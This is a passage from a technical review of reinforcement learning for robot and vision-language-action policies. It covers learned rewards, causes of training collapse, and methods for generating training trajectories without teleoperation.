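$$R_{SC}=-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i=1}^{|A|}\log\big(|A|\,\pi(i)\big)$$

Here |*A*| is the number of actions, 20 for this robot, and π(*i*) is the probability of action *i*. The bonus is 0 if all 20 actions are equally likely and 2.0 if one has a 90% probability and the others share the rest equally. The idea is that a well-trained policy is more certain when things are going well.

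The bonus also rewards confidence whether or not the robot is right. Yong and colleagues weight the bonus at 0.1 and success at 10. If a success counts as 1 before weighting, about 50 highly confident steps are worth as much as finishing the task. A robot could therefore collect reward without finishing, like the one that rocks back and forth to collect a progress reward. Their robots did not do this, and they finished most tasks faster than before. But training collapsed when the weight on confidence was much larger, so somebody still has to tune that weight.

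The paper reports a gain of up to 56 percentage points over imitation alone. On the mug-type task of finding and picking up an object, SPOC succeeds 14% of the time and VLLR 71%, but an earlier method that used RL with only the sparse reward had already reached 65%. VLLR improved on that method by between 1 and 10 points on the six tasks, so most of the improvement over imitation did not require a dense reward. Yong and colleagues also tested VLLR's parts separately on the mug-type task, where the certainty bonus alone gave 69% and the critic's head start alone gave 68%.

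### The shortage of recorded failures

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that learned reward models score too generously because they were trained on too few failures. They tested three such models on videos of real robots that people had scored from 0 to 100. ReWiND is trained on recordings of successes and on artificial failures made by altering those recordings. GVL prompts a general model, here GPT-5, to reason about the frames and score them. Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict progress. For each pair of attempts at the same task, Tian and colleagues checked whether the reward model ranked the two attempts in the same order as the human evaluator.

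On picking up and placing objects, the models agreed with people in 72 to 77% of pairs. On tasks with tools, such as wiping a whiteboard, agreement was 52 to 62%, and guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, but all three models kept raising the reward because the lid was still getting closer to the table. Clock-based labels encourage this error because a model trained on successful episodes learns what late frames look like, and a failed attempt can contain nearly all the same images.

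Tian and colleagues added examples of failures to GVL's prompt to test whether they would help. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Descriptions with video improved agreement by about 8% on simple tasks. On the hardest tasks, a gain of about 10% required video with a score for every moment. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so a new task might need its own examples.

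Recordings of robot failures are scarce. A language model can produce thousands of bad answers in minutes at no risk, while a robot has to fail in real time and may break something. Most public datasets are also made for imitation, so their makers filter the failures out. Laboratories already produce failures every day, so they could remedy part of the shortage just by keeping the recordings.

One objection is that the models missed these mistakes because they lacked information about force, touch and sound. Tian and colleagues reply that their human evaluators saw the same kind of evidence and still noticed the mistakes. This reply is convincing for a spilled drink or a lid that hits a bowl, but less so for the scratching robot. People watching that video could not judge the 3-kilonewton force either, and more recorded failures would not make it visible.

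### Rewards for following a recorded movement

A very general reward already exists for walking, crouching and other movements of the whole body. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a humanoid robot on 611 hours of motion capture, which records the positions of a person's joints many times a second. Software first converts each recording to the robot's proportions. At every step, the reward is higher the more closely the robot's pose and velocity match the recording. Penalties discourage jerky or unstable movement.

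Behaviour cloning could not use these recordings directly, because motion capture shows where a person's knee was but contains no commands for the robot's motors. RL finds those commands by trial and error in simulation, until the robot's knee follows the same path without the robot falling over. The recording also removes most of the exploration problem, because every frame supplies a target and the policy doesn't have to reach a success by chance.

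Luo and colleagues used the same reward for every movement and every training run. In simulation, the largest controller followed 99.6% of recordings from categories missing from its training data. An attempt counted as a failure if the height of the pelvis, a hand or a foot was off by more than 25 cm. On the physical robot, the controller completed 123 of 124 movements. It also stayed upright in 98.5% of runs in a comparison with OpenHomie, a controller trained specifically to walk at a commanded speed, which stayed upright in 43%. Most of OpenHomie's failures came at speeds above about 2 metres per second, and the gap was much smaller at ordinary walking speeds.

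People still had to tune the reward's weights. Luo and colleagues adapted well-tuned settings from an earlier system and used them for more than 8,000 kinds of movement. This avoids tuning the weights for each movement, but the method needs a large collection of motion capture and a great deal of computation. The main training run used 128 graphics processors for a week, about 21,000 processor-hours, to train a network of 42 million parameters. The network is less than a hundredth of the size of a typical VLA and takes no camera images.

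The tracking reward also scores only the robot's body movement, so a robot can reproduce a reaching movement perfectly and still close its hand next to the mug. To carry out tasks, Luo and colleagues put a VLA on top of the controller and trained it by imitation on 200 to 3,900 teleoperated episodes per task. Its success rate averaged 75% over five tasks, with 10 to 20 trials of each. The tracking reward replaced reward engineering for movement, but the robot still learned what to do with objects such as an apple or a soda can from human teleoperation.

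### The work that remains

*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 review, recommends accounting separately for running the models, searching for a reward, training the final policy, and human supervision. By this accounting, reward-writing models save an engineer's time mainly by using more computation in the search. This is worthwhile when a policy trains in half an hour, but 40 attempts at a training run as large as SONIC's would take 840,000 processor-hours. Video reward models and tracking rewards avoid a new search for each task, but they depend on large collections of recordings. Laboratories tend to throw away the recordings that would improve the video models most.

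With all of these methods, people still have to decide what counts as success and check how the robot achieves it. Copying planners also requires a success test, if only to evaluate the finished policy. Checking for loopholes takes more work in RL, however, because training reinforces any behaviour that scores well, even throwing the package, while imitating a sensible planner does not reward such behaviour. By late 2026, the labour argument is therefore fairly weak for simulated tasks with a clear, measurable result, but stronger for tasks where the manner of doing them matters and nobody has found a way to measure it.

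## Why reinforcement learning can destabilise a large policy

A policy can collapse during RL even when its reward function is exactly right. Suppose the reward for the mug task is 1 for a secure grasp and 0 otherwise, with no loopholes, and training starts from a policy that already succeeds in one attempt out of seven. A few hundred updates later, the robot may be turning on the spot and never reach a mug. An engineer can usually distinguish this failure from a badly written reward using the training log, because in a collapse the total reward falls as the behaviour gets worse, whereas with a bad reward it rises. Rewriting the reward won't necessarily fix a collapse.

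### Shifting data and noisy gradients

If one update damages a policy during behaviour cloning, the next batch still contains the expert's actions and pulls the policy back towards them. In RL, the damaged policy collects the next batch itself. If an update makes the robot avoid doorways, the new data contain few visits to other rooms and perhaps no mugs, so they don't show what the policy used to do right. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* points out that, in the worst case, every attempt fails after an unstable update and RL has no successes to learn from.

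The updates are also noisy. PPO and related algorithms estimate the direction of improvement as

$$\nabla J\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{episodes}}\;\sum_t A_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t,g),$$

where *N* is the number of episodes in the batch and *A* is the advantage. If rewards are rare, this average depends heavily on luck. At SPOC's 14% success rate on the mug-type task, 22% of ten-episode batches contain no success and 15% contain three or more. The policy is equally good in both cases, but the updates are very different. Halving the noise takes four times as many episodes, which is affordable in a fast simulator but rarely on a physical robot.

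### A critic trained on its own estimates

The critic reduces this noise by judging an action before the episode ends, but it can be unstable too. Its usual training target for the value of a situation *s* is

$$r+\gamma V(s'),$$

the reward just received plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next situation. Researchers call this *bootstrapping*. It saves the critic from having to wait for the final outcome, but an error in one estimate can spread to others.

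van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate the danger with an example published by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in 1997. In household terms, a robot moves from a hallway into a kitchen, where it stays for a while. There are no rewards, so both places have a true value of 0. The critic has a single weight *w*, and its estimates are *w* for the hallway and 2*w* for the kitchen. If training updates only the hallway, with step size α, the change is

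$$\Delta w=\alpha(\gamma\cdot 2w-w)=\alpha(2\gamma-1)w.$$

With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.1, *w* grows by 9.8% per update, and after 100 updates it is about 11,000 times its original size. Every increase in the hallway estimate raises the kitchen estimate by twice as much, so the hallway estimate never reaches its target. If training also updates the kitchen estimate as often as the robot is there, *w* shrinks to 0.

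The runaway growth requires three conditions, which Sutton and Barto named the *deadly triad*: the critic uses *function approximation*, meaning that situations share weights; it bootstraps; and it learns *off-policy*, from data whose mix of situations differs from what the current policy would encounter. The estimates can diverge without a large network, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites another small example, from 1995, that uses no deep network. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the root cause is that bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise a fixed objective. Behaviour cloning does, which is a large part of why it trains more smoothly.

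PPO discards each batch after use, so it learns almost entirely on-policy and avoids the third condition, off-policy training. This lowers the risk of divergence, although *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that on-policy training can diverge as well. Methods for physical robots often reuse old data because every attempt takes real time, and this makes training off-policy again.

van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often the triad causes trouble in practice, using 336 versions of an algorithm called Q-learning on 57 Atari games, with three runs of each. The rewards and the discount factor limited true values to 100, so any estimate above 100 had to be wrong. Under plain Q-learning, 61% of runs produced such estimates, some of them above a million. None grew without bound, though, and many later came back down to plausible values.

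Plain Q-learning was less stable with larger networks, producing impossible value estimates in 67% of runs, compared with 53% for the smallest network. With double Q-learning, the rate was about 10% at every size. Double Q-learning chooses the next action with one copy of the network and scores it with a slowly updated copy, so the target moves less and a chance overestimate is less likely to feed back into training. The larger networks also played better. All the networks were tiny by current standards, with 64 to 512 hidden units, but the results show that the effect of size can depend on the algorithm.

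### Dangers for a policy that already works

A bad update can do more harm to a policy trained by imitation than to an untrained one, because the trained policy has useful behaviour to lose. RL can damage the trained policy in three other ways.

The critic is usually new. Imitation doesn't need one, so the critic's output layer starts with random weights, and its early judgements of the policy's actions are close to random too. PPO relies on these judgements more than one might expect. It computes the advantage as a weighted sum of the critic's later surprises:

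$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\big[r_{t+l}+\gamma V(s_{t+l+1})-V(s_{t+l})\big].$$

With the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, each term in the sum has 0.94 times the weight of the one before. A reward 20 steps ahead is counted at 29% of its size, and one 100 steps ahead at 0.2%. In a long episode, the update to an early action therefore depends almost entirely on the critic.

Training the critic can also overwrite what the policy has learned if the two share a network, because it changes the shared layers. A feature that helped the policy locate a handle may turn into one that helps predict reward, and the policy's output layer then receives inputs it was never trained on.

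Finally, many PPO programs include an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over many actions so that it keeps exploring. With 20 commands, the entropy is 3.0 when all are equally likely and 0.62 when one has a 90% probability and the others share the rest equally. At a weight of 0.2, the bonus gives the uniform policy almost 0.5 more per step. Early in training, the task reward is zero on nearly every step and the new critic's estimates are mostly noise, so the entropy bonus is the most consistent signal and pushes the policy to become less certain.

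### Early transformers that failed to learn

The belief that RL works poorly with large networks comes partly from experience with transformers, the architecture behind today's language models and VLAs. In 2019, most RL agents that needed memory used an LSTM, an older recurrent network, because standard transformers often performed no better than chance. *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (Parisotto, Song and colleagues, 2019) compared the two on 30 simulated 3D tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a person scores 100. The LSTM scored 99 and a 12-layer transformer scored 5.

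A standard transformer adds each layer's output to the signal and then normalises the result. Parisotto and colleagues normalised only the input to each layer's computations, so that the original signal could pass through the whole network unchanged. This raised the score from 5 to 107 while the number of weights stayed at 28.6 million. On a maze task, training still diverged under 4 of 25 combinations of settings. They then replaced each addition with a learned gate that let little new information through at first. This network, GTrXL, scored 118 and did not diverge under any of the 25 combinations. A thinner GTrXL with 22.4 million weights still scored 112, so the extra weights in the gates don't explain the improvement.

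Parisotto and colleagues suggest that their changes let the network begin by reacting to the current image and learn to use its memory later. Other remedies followed, including the special initial weights that *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes. PoliFormer, a large transformer for navigation, later learned from scratch by RL. A pretrained policy already has useful features, so the main problem in fine-tuning is keeping them.

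### FLaRe: four choices that prevented collapse

*FLaRe* (Hu, Hendrix and colleagues, 2024) started from a version of the SPOC policy that had learned by imitating planners on 100,000 episodes, and trained it further using RL with a sparse reward, separately for each task. Training ran in simulated houses for 20 million steps on navigation tasks and 50 million on tasks that involve picking up objects. Each PPO update used 128 steps from each of 32 simulated robots. The total of 4,096 steps is only about seven full-length episodes of Fetch, the task of finding an object and picking it up.

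Hu and colleagues made four choices to keep training stable:

- They used PPO instead of an off-policy algorithm, since simulated data are cheap enough to discard.
- They cut the learning rate to a tenth of the value that had worked for PPO from scratch on one of the same tasks.
- They removed the entropy bonus.
- They gave the policy and the critic separate networks. Both started from the pretrained weights, but the critic had a new output layer.

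Hu and colleagues measured success rates in houses the policy had not seen. They also ran PIRLNav, an earlier method for fine-tuning imitation policies, with the same sparse reward for two to three times as many steps.

| Task | SPOC, imitation only | PIRLNav | FLaRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 55.0% | 20.0% | 85.0% |
| Find and pick up an object (Fetch) | 14.0% | 0.0% | 66.9% |
| Pick up an object in view | 90.1% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
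| Visit every room | 40.5% | 12.5% | 70.4% |

PIRLNav performed worse than the imitation policy on every task, even though FLaRe made large gains with the same reward. PIRLNav was designed for a smaller network and a single task, and more tuning might have helped. Still, RL clearly failed here for reasons other than the reward.

To test the four choices, Hu and colleagues reversed them one at a time on Fetch. They replaced PPO with SAC, an off-policy algorithm; multiplied the learning rate by ten; added an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.2; and let the policy and critic share their transformer layers. Each change quickly reduced success to zero.

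The result is striking, but the four tests are not equally informative. SAC has its own entropy bonus, so switching to it reversed two choices at once. The entropy-bonus test used a weight of 0.2, which is large for PPO, where 0.01 is more typical, and a smaller bonus might have done no harm. The paper's list of settings gives the higher learning rate as the one FLaRe used, but this is probably a misprint, since the text and the ablation both imply the lower rate. The test of the shared network is easier to interpret, although it covers only one task.

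FLaRe also learned tasks for which SPOC had seen no demonstrations. It succeeded 71% of the time when told to find, for example, the largest apple, 92% when sent to a type of room, and 80% when asked for something with a particular use, such as something to sit on. A policy with SPOC's architecture, trained on a million extra frames of demonstrations for each task, reached 55%, 75% and 62% on the same tasks. To add a task, Hu and colleagues needed only a success test and a set of instructions.

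Once training was stable, a simple penalty could also adjust the robot's behaviour. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each collision reduced collisions on Fetch from 10.0 to 3.1 per episode after six hours of training, while the success rate stayed at 67%. The robot did not avoid the penalty by standing still, perhaps because it had already learned to finish the task.

In 46 trials on a physical robot in an unfamiliar apartment, FLaRe averaged 81% success across the four original tasks, compared with 50% for SPOC. These figures exclude the separate grasping routine. When grasping also had to succeed, Fetch success was 56% for FLaRe and 11% for SPOC, on only nine trials each.

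Hu and colleagues attribute the collapses to the abrupt switch from imitation to RL in a high-capacity policy. But RL updated only a six-layer transformer with a width of 512, which probably has around 20 million weights, and the image encoder was frozen. That is less than a hundredth of the size of a typical VLA. The collapses are good evidence that fine-tuning is delicate, but they can't be due to billions of parameters.

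### Collapse and recovery in VLAs

Two studies from 2026 examined the problem on VLAs. *FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) focused on *initial unlearning*, a drop in performance as soon as a policy moves from stored data to its own attempts. A critic trained only on demonstrations has seen few of the policy's mistakes. Standard methods keep its estimates for unfamiliar actions low to prevent overestimation. When the robot starts practising, a mediocre new action may earn more than these low estimates predict. The critic then wrongly rates it above the demonstrated action, and the policy moves towards the worse one.

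FORCE adds a preparatory stage in which the robot runs its current policy and the training program mixes these attempts, including failures, with the demonstrations. The critic trains on this mixture before full online practice begins, so its training data already includes the situations the policy gets into. During practice, FORCE also filters what the policy imitates. It samples several actions from the policy, scores them with the critic, and copies only those that score at least as well as the average, unless the action the robot originally took already meets that threshold.

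On a simulated cube-stacking task, FORCE reached 80% success after 18,000 steps of practice with its preparatory stage and 28,000 without it. Across four tasks, the stage cut the steps needed by about a third. Without it, performance dropped at the start of practice. This initial unlearning delayed the policy, but it recovered and reached 80% success on all four tasks.

On six tasks with a physical arm, average success was 45% after imitation, 48% after preparation for online practice and 98% after the practice itself, which took 20 to 40 minutes per task. Success at inserting a USB plug fell from 75% to 60% after preparation, then rose to 100% with practice. FORCE can build on π0, which has billions of parameters, but Zhang and colleagues describe the action policy and the critics as two-layer networks with 256 units per layer. If RL changed only these small networks, the results provide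 little evidence about updating a whole VLA.

*Scaling by Diversified Experience* reports a more severe collapse. Its model, SyVLA, has a 3-billion-parameter backbone and learned to fold shirts on a physical robot, first from several hundred demonstrations and then by RL. The reward was simple and reliable, since a person pressed a key to report whether each attempt had succeeded. The critic was a separate network of about 100 million parameters that had already been trained on the demonstrations. Each update combined the robot's own attempts with similar expert examples.

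The full method succeeded in 86% of attempts. Without the expert examples, success fell to 21%, and a single update could introduce bad habits or a large drop in performance. With randomly chosen expert examples it was 79%, so having expert data at all mattered more than choosing similar examples. When extra imitation on the same number of new episodes replaced RL, success was 71%. If each figure comes from 14 attempts, as in the paper's main tests, the gain from RL over extra imitation is two successful attempts and could easily be chance, while the difference between 86% and 21% is far too large to be easily explained that way.

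The most informative test changed only how the expert examples were used in the update. When the critic assigned them advantages in the standard way, gradients exploded within 1,000 updates and the success rate fell to zero. The same happened when the researchers removed the robot's own attempts and trained only on the fixed expert set, so shifting data were not the cause. They attribute the failure to the critic giving some expert actions negative advantages.

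A likely reason this is so destructive is that the data never change. In ordinary RL, an action that becomes improbable soon disappears from new batches, but in a fixed dataset it keeps coming back. Each time, training lowers its probability further, and the log-probability has no lower limit. To counter this, SyVLA gives every expert action an advantage of 1, which turns that part of the update into behaviour cloning, and limits the advantages of the robot's own actions to between −0.8 and 0.8.

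The researchers also tried two other RL methods on shirt folding. SimpleVLA-RL, which does not officially support flow-matching models such as SyVLA, reached 36% and had occasional gradient explosions. Pi-RL, which does support them, reached 71% but often drove the arm into the table. The researchers suspect this was caused by the random noise Pi-RL adds to the movements for exploration. A later paper, *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026), proposes controlling exploration noise in a flow-matching VLA.

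### Should the policy and critic share a network?

Hu and colleagues found that sharing layers between the policy and the critic destroyed performance, but Liu and colleagues found that sharing layers worked about as well as a separate critic in OpenVLA, a model several hundred times larger. The two set-ups differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Hu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
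|---|---|---|
| Task | Search a house and pick up an object | Move an object on a table to a plate |
| Episode length | Up to 600 steps, 258 on average after RL | About 20 steps in planner demonstrations |
| Weights that RL changes | All transformer layers | Small low-rank additions |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 1 |
| Input to the policy | Images from the whole episode so far | Current image only |
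| Reward | Task completion | 0.1 for grasping and holding, 1 for placing |

The low-rank updates are probably important. Liu and colleagues froze OpenVLA's original weights and trained a correction to each weight matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, a rank-32 correction has about 262,000 trainable numbers, or 1.6% as many. The critic can still change the shared features, but only in a limited number of directions, whereas in FLaRe's shared version it could change every weight in the shared layers.

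Episode length may matter just as much. In a 20-step episode, the final reward directly affects the advantage of even the earliest actions, so a poor critic does less harm. When Fetch takes 258 steps, the advantage of early actions depends almost entirely on the critic's estimates. These are hard to learn because the critic has to estimate the value of a half-finished search from everything the robot has seen so far. Its errors are probably larger as a result and disturb the shared layers more.

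The other differences seem less important. Liu and colleagues warmed up OpenVLA on 140 demonstrations, but training without the warm-up reached a similar reward in about twice as many steps. More passes over each batch slowed their training without improving it, and they report no collapse. Sampling actions much more randomly did hinder learning, which fits FLaRe's result with the entropy bonus.

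Several VLA methods from 2026 try to keep the critic from destabilising the policy. *OVOGO* (2026) uses a critic with its own frozen image and language encoders and only 7.8 million trainable weights. *RL Token* (2026) trains a small policy and critic beside the VLA and keeps the small policy's movements close to the VLA's. *TEMPO* (2026) freezes the backbone and keeps the action critic's gradients from reaching it. In the *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026), a separate vision-language model scores the data, and the policy learns from the scored data by supervised training.

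*ALOE* (2026) updates all of π0.5, about 3 billion parameters, except the vision encoders, and uses a separate group of critics. This suggests that a large VLA does not need low-rank updates if the critic has its own network. Repeating Liu and colleagues' comparison on a long task, once with low-rank updates and once with all weights trainable, would test this directly. Until someone does that, a separate critic is the safer choice for long tasks, and a shared one is reasonable for short tasks when memory is limited.

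### Is size the cause?

Most of the evidence points to the training recipe as the cause of instability. Moving the normalisation raised a transformer from near-random play to human level without adding any weights. FLaRe's small network collapsed when Hu and colleagues reversed any one of four choices in its recipe, while Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for about 42 hours on one graphics processor without a collapse. These experiments used different tasks, so they do not show that large models are as stable as small ones. The Atari results suggest that size can make a fragile algorithm worse. None of these studies trained VLAs of several sizes on the same task with the same recipe.

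A good training recipe is harder to find for a large policy. A group can try dozens of learning rates on a 20-million-parameter policy, but each failed run on a VLA takes much more compute, and limited memory leads groups to take shortcuts such as using a shared critic. On physical robots, the number of attempts at each task is an even tighter limit. SyVLA's RL stage allowed at most 200 attempts per task, too few to average out the noise in the gradient or to train a critic from scratch.

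Instability is therefore a better reason to begin with imitation than to avoid RL. FLaRe, FORCE, SyVLA and the OpenVLA experiments all started RL from a policy already trained on demonstrations, so RL had successful attempts to learn from. The most reliable remedies for instability kept the policy close to what it had already learned, through small updates, expert examples or restrictions on which weights could change.

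## How training trajectories are generated without teleoperation

A policy meant to handle many objects in many homes needs far more demonstrations than people can easily record by teleoperation, so several groups have written programs that generate trajectories instead.

### What human-steered data costs

*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the most varied datasets that people have recorded with a robot arm. The dataset contains 76,000 successful episodes, about 350 hours of movement, from 564 places in 52 buildings. Fifty people with 18 robots at 13 institutions took a year to collect it, an average of seven hours of recordings per person.

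Recording is only part of the work of collecting data by teleoperation. For each new place, an operator wheels in the robot on its desk, positions and calibrates the cameras, and enters a list of possible tasks. After at most 100 episodes, or about 20 minutes of recordings, the operator moves the robot elsewhere. Roughly 16,000 attempts failed, in addition to those that succeeded. Crowd workers then wrote instructions for the episodes, and *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes another round of cleaning that removed long pauses and redid the instructions.

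People can record much faster if they stay in one place. In *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (2019), 54 people controlled robots remotely and recorded 111 hours in a week, but on only three tasks. At that rate, 350 hours would take about three weeks. Equipment is no longer the main obstacle, since the two-armed recording station in *MolmoAct2* costs less than $6,000. It is expensive to have people record in many different places, but a simulator can supply those places cheaply.

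### From a virtual room to a saved trajectory

*MolmoB0T* (2026) describes MolmoBot-Engine, a program that the research institute Ai2 released in March 2026. To produce an example of a robot arm putting a mug into a box, the program picks one of more than 200,000 virtual indoor scenes and adds the mug and the box at random positions within the arm's reach. It then varies the lights, the surface textures and physical properties such as friction. It places cameras at random around the workspace, and tries again if the objects and the gripper aren't in view. This variation, called *domain randomisation*, is meant to stop the policy from relying on details that will be different on a physical robot.

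Next, the program chooses a grasp from a library pre-computed for each object. Each grasp is a gripper position and angle from which the fingers would hold the object. The program ranks the mug's grasps, preferring those close to the gripper's current position and to the mug's centre of mass. It rejects any in which the gripper would hit something, checks which of the rest the arm can reach, and uses the best one left. These steps rely on privileged information about the mug's exact shape and position.

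The arm then follows a fixed script: approach, grasp, lift, move above the box, lower and release, back off, and return to rest. A planner computes a path for each phase. For a fixed arm, it interpolates between positions. A mobile robot with two arms has 23 degrees of freedom to coordinate, so the planner uses an optimiser that searches for collision-free paths. To open a door, the gripper follows an arc around the hinge, and to open a drawer, it follows a straight line along the rail. The simulator stores the positions of the hinge and the rail.

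The program adds random noise to each command, in proportion to the size of the movement, so that the recordings don't only show the arm on an ideal path. A 2 cm movement gets noise with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and a stationary gripper gets none. If the mug slips or the grasp fails, the script starts again from the approach, so that the recording includes a recovery. The program discards episodes that need more than three restarts, as well as those that end in failure. An episode counts as a success only if at least half of the mug's weight rests on the box and the box has not moved more than 10 cm or turned more than 45 degrees.

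The planner's success rate ranges from about 25% for opening cabinets and drawers with the mobile robot to about 80% for picking things up with the fixed arm. Failed attempts use up only computer time. The resulting dataset, MolmoBot-Data, has 1.7 million trajectories totaling 5,704 hours of movement. Producing it took about 6,500 hours on A100 graphics processors, which would cost roughly $17,000 to $34,000 to rent, or one to two cents per trajectory. A policy trained on these data alone succeeded in 79% of pick-and-place trials on a physical arm.

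*MolmoB0T* estimates that one processor produces data 2.6 times as fast as one human demonstrator, assuming that a person needs three hours to record one hour of usable data. On that assumption, recording the whole dataset by hand would take about 17,000 working hours, or more than eight years for one full-time operator. A hundred processors can generate it in three days without any robots.

The robot's actions are less varied than in DROID. About 93% of the trajectories show it picking something up or moving it somewhere else, while DROID's instructions contain 86 different verbs. Discarding failures also makes easy situations overrepresented in the dataset. If half of the cabinets are easy, and the planner opens 40% of those but only 10% of the others, four-fifths of the saved trajectories show easy cabinets.

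### Adapting a few human demonstrations

A task like loading a coffee machine is harder to script, but a person can demonstrate the difficult parts a few times, and a program can adapt the demonstrations to new scenes. *MimicGen* (Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 across 18 tasks.

MimicGen cuts each demonstration into segments that involve one object each, such as grasping a mug. In a new scene, it moves every gripper position in the segment along with the object:

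$$G'_t=O'\,O^{-1}\,G_t.$$

*G* is the gripper's pose (its position and orientation) at step *t* of the demonstration, *O* is the mug's pose in the demonstration, and *O′* is the mug's pose in the new scene. All are 4 by 4 matrices. The product *O*⁻¹*G* gives the gripper's pose relative to the mug, and multiplying by *O′* gives the gripper's new pose in the room. If the gripper was 10 cm in front of the handle in the demonstration, it will be in the new scene too, even if the mug has turned round. The program joins the segments with straight-line movements, runs the result, and keeps it if the task succeeds.

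On most of the tasks that Mandlekar and colleagues compared, policies trained on 200 trajectories generated from 10 demonstrations did about as well as policies trained on 200 human demonstrations. Using 1,000 generated trajectories improved the policies a lot, but using 5,000 was little better, perhaps because the generated trajectories contain few different ways of doing the task. In one gear-assembly dataset, more than 850 of the 1,000 trajectories came from three demonstrations. Only 8% of the attempts to generate a trajectory for that dataset succeeded, yet the policy trained on it succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

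The results on a physical arm were much weaker, with 36% success at stacking and 14% at loading a coffee machine. Mandlekar and colleagues suspect that the movements joining the segments were the cause, because they had lengthened them for safety and these movements have little to do with what the cameras see. The method also needs a person to list the segments in order, and it requires a test for when each segment ends and the position of each object. Later versions extend it to two arms (DexMimicGen) or use a motion planner to join the segments (SkillMimicGen).

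All these versions mainly replay positions, which often fails when the robot has to push, hold and turn an object. *Physics-Driven Data Generation for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Trajectory Optimization* (Yang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a robot hand and two pairs of robot arms that had to turn over a cube or a large box. For each type of robot, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset turned a small virtual cube with their fingers 24 times, which took about seven minutes. A program then converted the finger movements to the robot's proportions. When these movements were replayed in simulation, only 4 to 6 of the 24 attempts succeeded, depending on the robot, because the robot easily lost contact with the object.

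Their method, known as PhysicsGen, therefore adjusts each movement by *trajectory optimisation*. Leaving out the weights on each term, it searches for robot commands *u* that minimise

$$\sum_t\Big(\lVert x_t-\hat x_t\rVert^2+\lVert u_t\rVert^2\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t).$$

Here *x* is the state of the robot and the box, *x̂* is their state in the converted demonstration, and *f* is the simulator's physics, so the box can move only if something pushes it. Repeating the search with different sizes, weights, friction and starting positions turns each demonstration into many trajectories. Depending on the robot, 72 to 82% of 3,000 searches succeeded.

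A policy trained on 500 of these trajectories turned the box correctly in 17 of 23 attempts on a pair of physical arms, compared with 6 of 23 for a policy trained only on the 24 original demonstrations. Both policies received the box's position from a motion-capture system rather than camera images.

The seven minutes of human demonstration narrow the planner's search to contact sequences similar to one that worked. Without them, the planner would have too many sequences to search. If each of four fingers can touch the cube or not, there are 16 combinations at any moment and about a trillion sequences over ten moments.

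### Small RL specialists as a source of data

RL can also discover useful contacts that nobody has demonstrated. Researchers can train a small policy on a single task with RL, record its successes, and train a large model to copy them. *RLDG* (2024) does this to fine-tune the robot foundation models OpenVLA and Octo. Because RL is applied only to the small policy, which is easy to retrain, a collapse in training doesn't harm the large model. Researchers can also use RL only for the most precise part of a task and have people demonstrate the rest.

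But the specialist needs a reward. *RDGen* (Zhu, Zou et al., 2026) trained one in simulation to put a cube into a box. Besides the task reward, its reward function has nine weights, on terms that include standing still, collisions, progress in each direction, and straying from a straight line to the target. The progress terms subtract as much for a retreat as they add for an advance, much like potential-based shaping. Still, a specialist that receives the object's coordinates and loses reward for leaving the straight line is learning roughly what a planner would compute directly. Zhu and colleagues expect folding clothes or tightening screws to need carefully engineered rewards.

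The specialist moved much more smoothly than a robot steered by a person. In the cube task, Zhu and colleagues measured less than a fifth as much jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A π0 policy trained on the specialist's data put the cube in the box in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 6 of 10 for a policy trained on human data. For a bottle, the results were 10 of 10 and 7 of 10. With so few trials, either difference could be due to chance.

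*Beyond Human Demonstrations* (2025) compares RL-generated and human training data on LIBERO, a suite of simulated tasks. A VLA trained on trajectories from a modified RL method, which uses a diffusion model to produce smooth, consistent movements, had an average success rate of 81.9%, compared with 76.6% for human data. Data from a more conventional RL method did worse than human data, at 69.3%.

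A model trained to copy a specialist can also fall well short of the specialist's skill. In *Beyond Policy Patches*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a specialist to take over from a VLA for the last stage of a peg-assembly task, and the combination succeeded every time. When they fine-tuned the VLA on ten of the resulting trajectories and removed the specialist, it succeeded in 18 of 30 trials. The VLA had copied the specialist's jitter along with its useful corrections.

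Their remedy, REPAIR, keeps the specialist available as a teacher. For each situation the VLA reaches, the specialist proposes several actions, and its critic determines how much weight each one gets as a training target. After this training, the VLA completed all 30 trials on each of six physical tasks without the specialist's help. The process still took a lot of human work. The VLA had started from 50 or 100 teleoperated demonstrations per task, and people marked the critical stages and intervened during the specialists' training.

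### Imagined videos with inferred actions

Towels and liquids are difficult to simulate accurately, which limits any method that depends on a simulator. *DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a *video world model*, a network that takes an image and an instruction and generates a video of what might happen next. The model is fine-tuned on recordings of people steering the robot, so that it learns how this robot looks and moves. Given a photograph of a table and an instruction to water the flowers, the model then generates a video of the robot doing so.

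The video contains no motor commands, so a second network, called an *inverse dynamics model*, infers the actions that would lead from one frame to another. The policy then learns from the frames and the inferred actions as if they were an ordinary demonstration.

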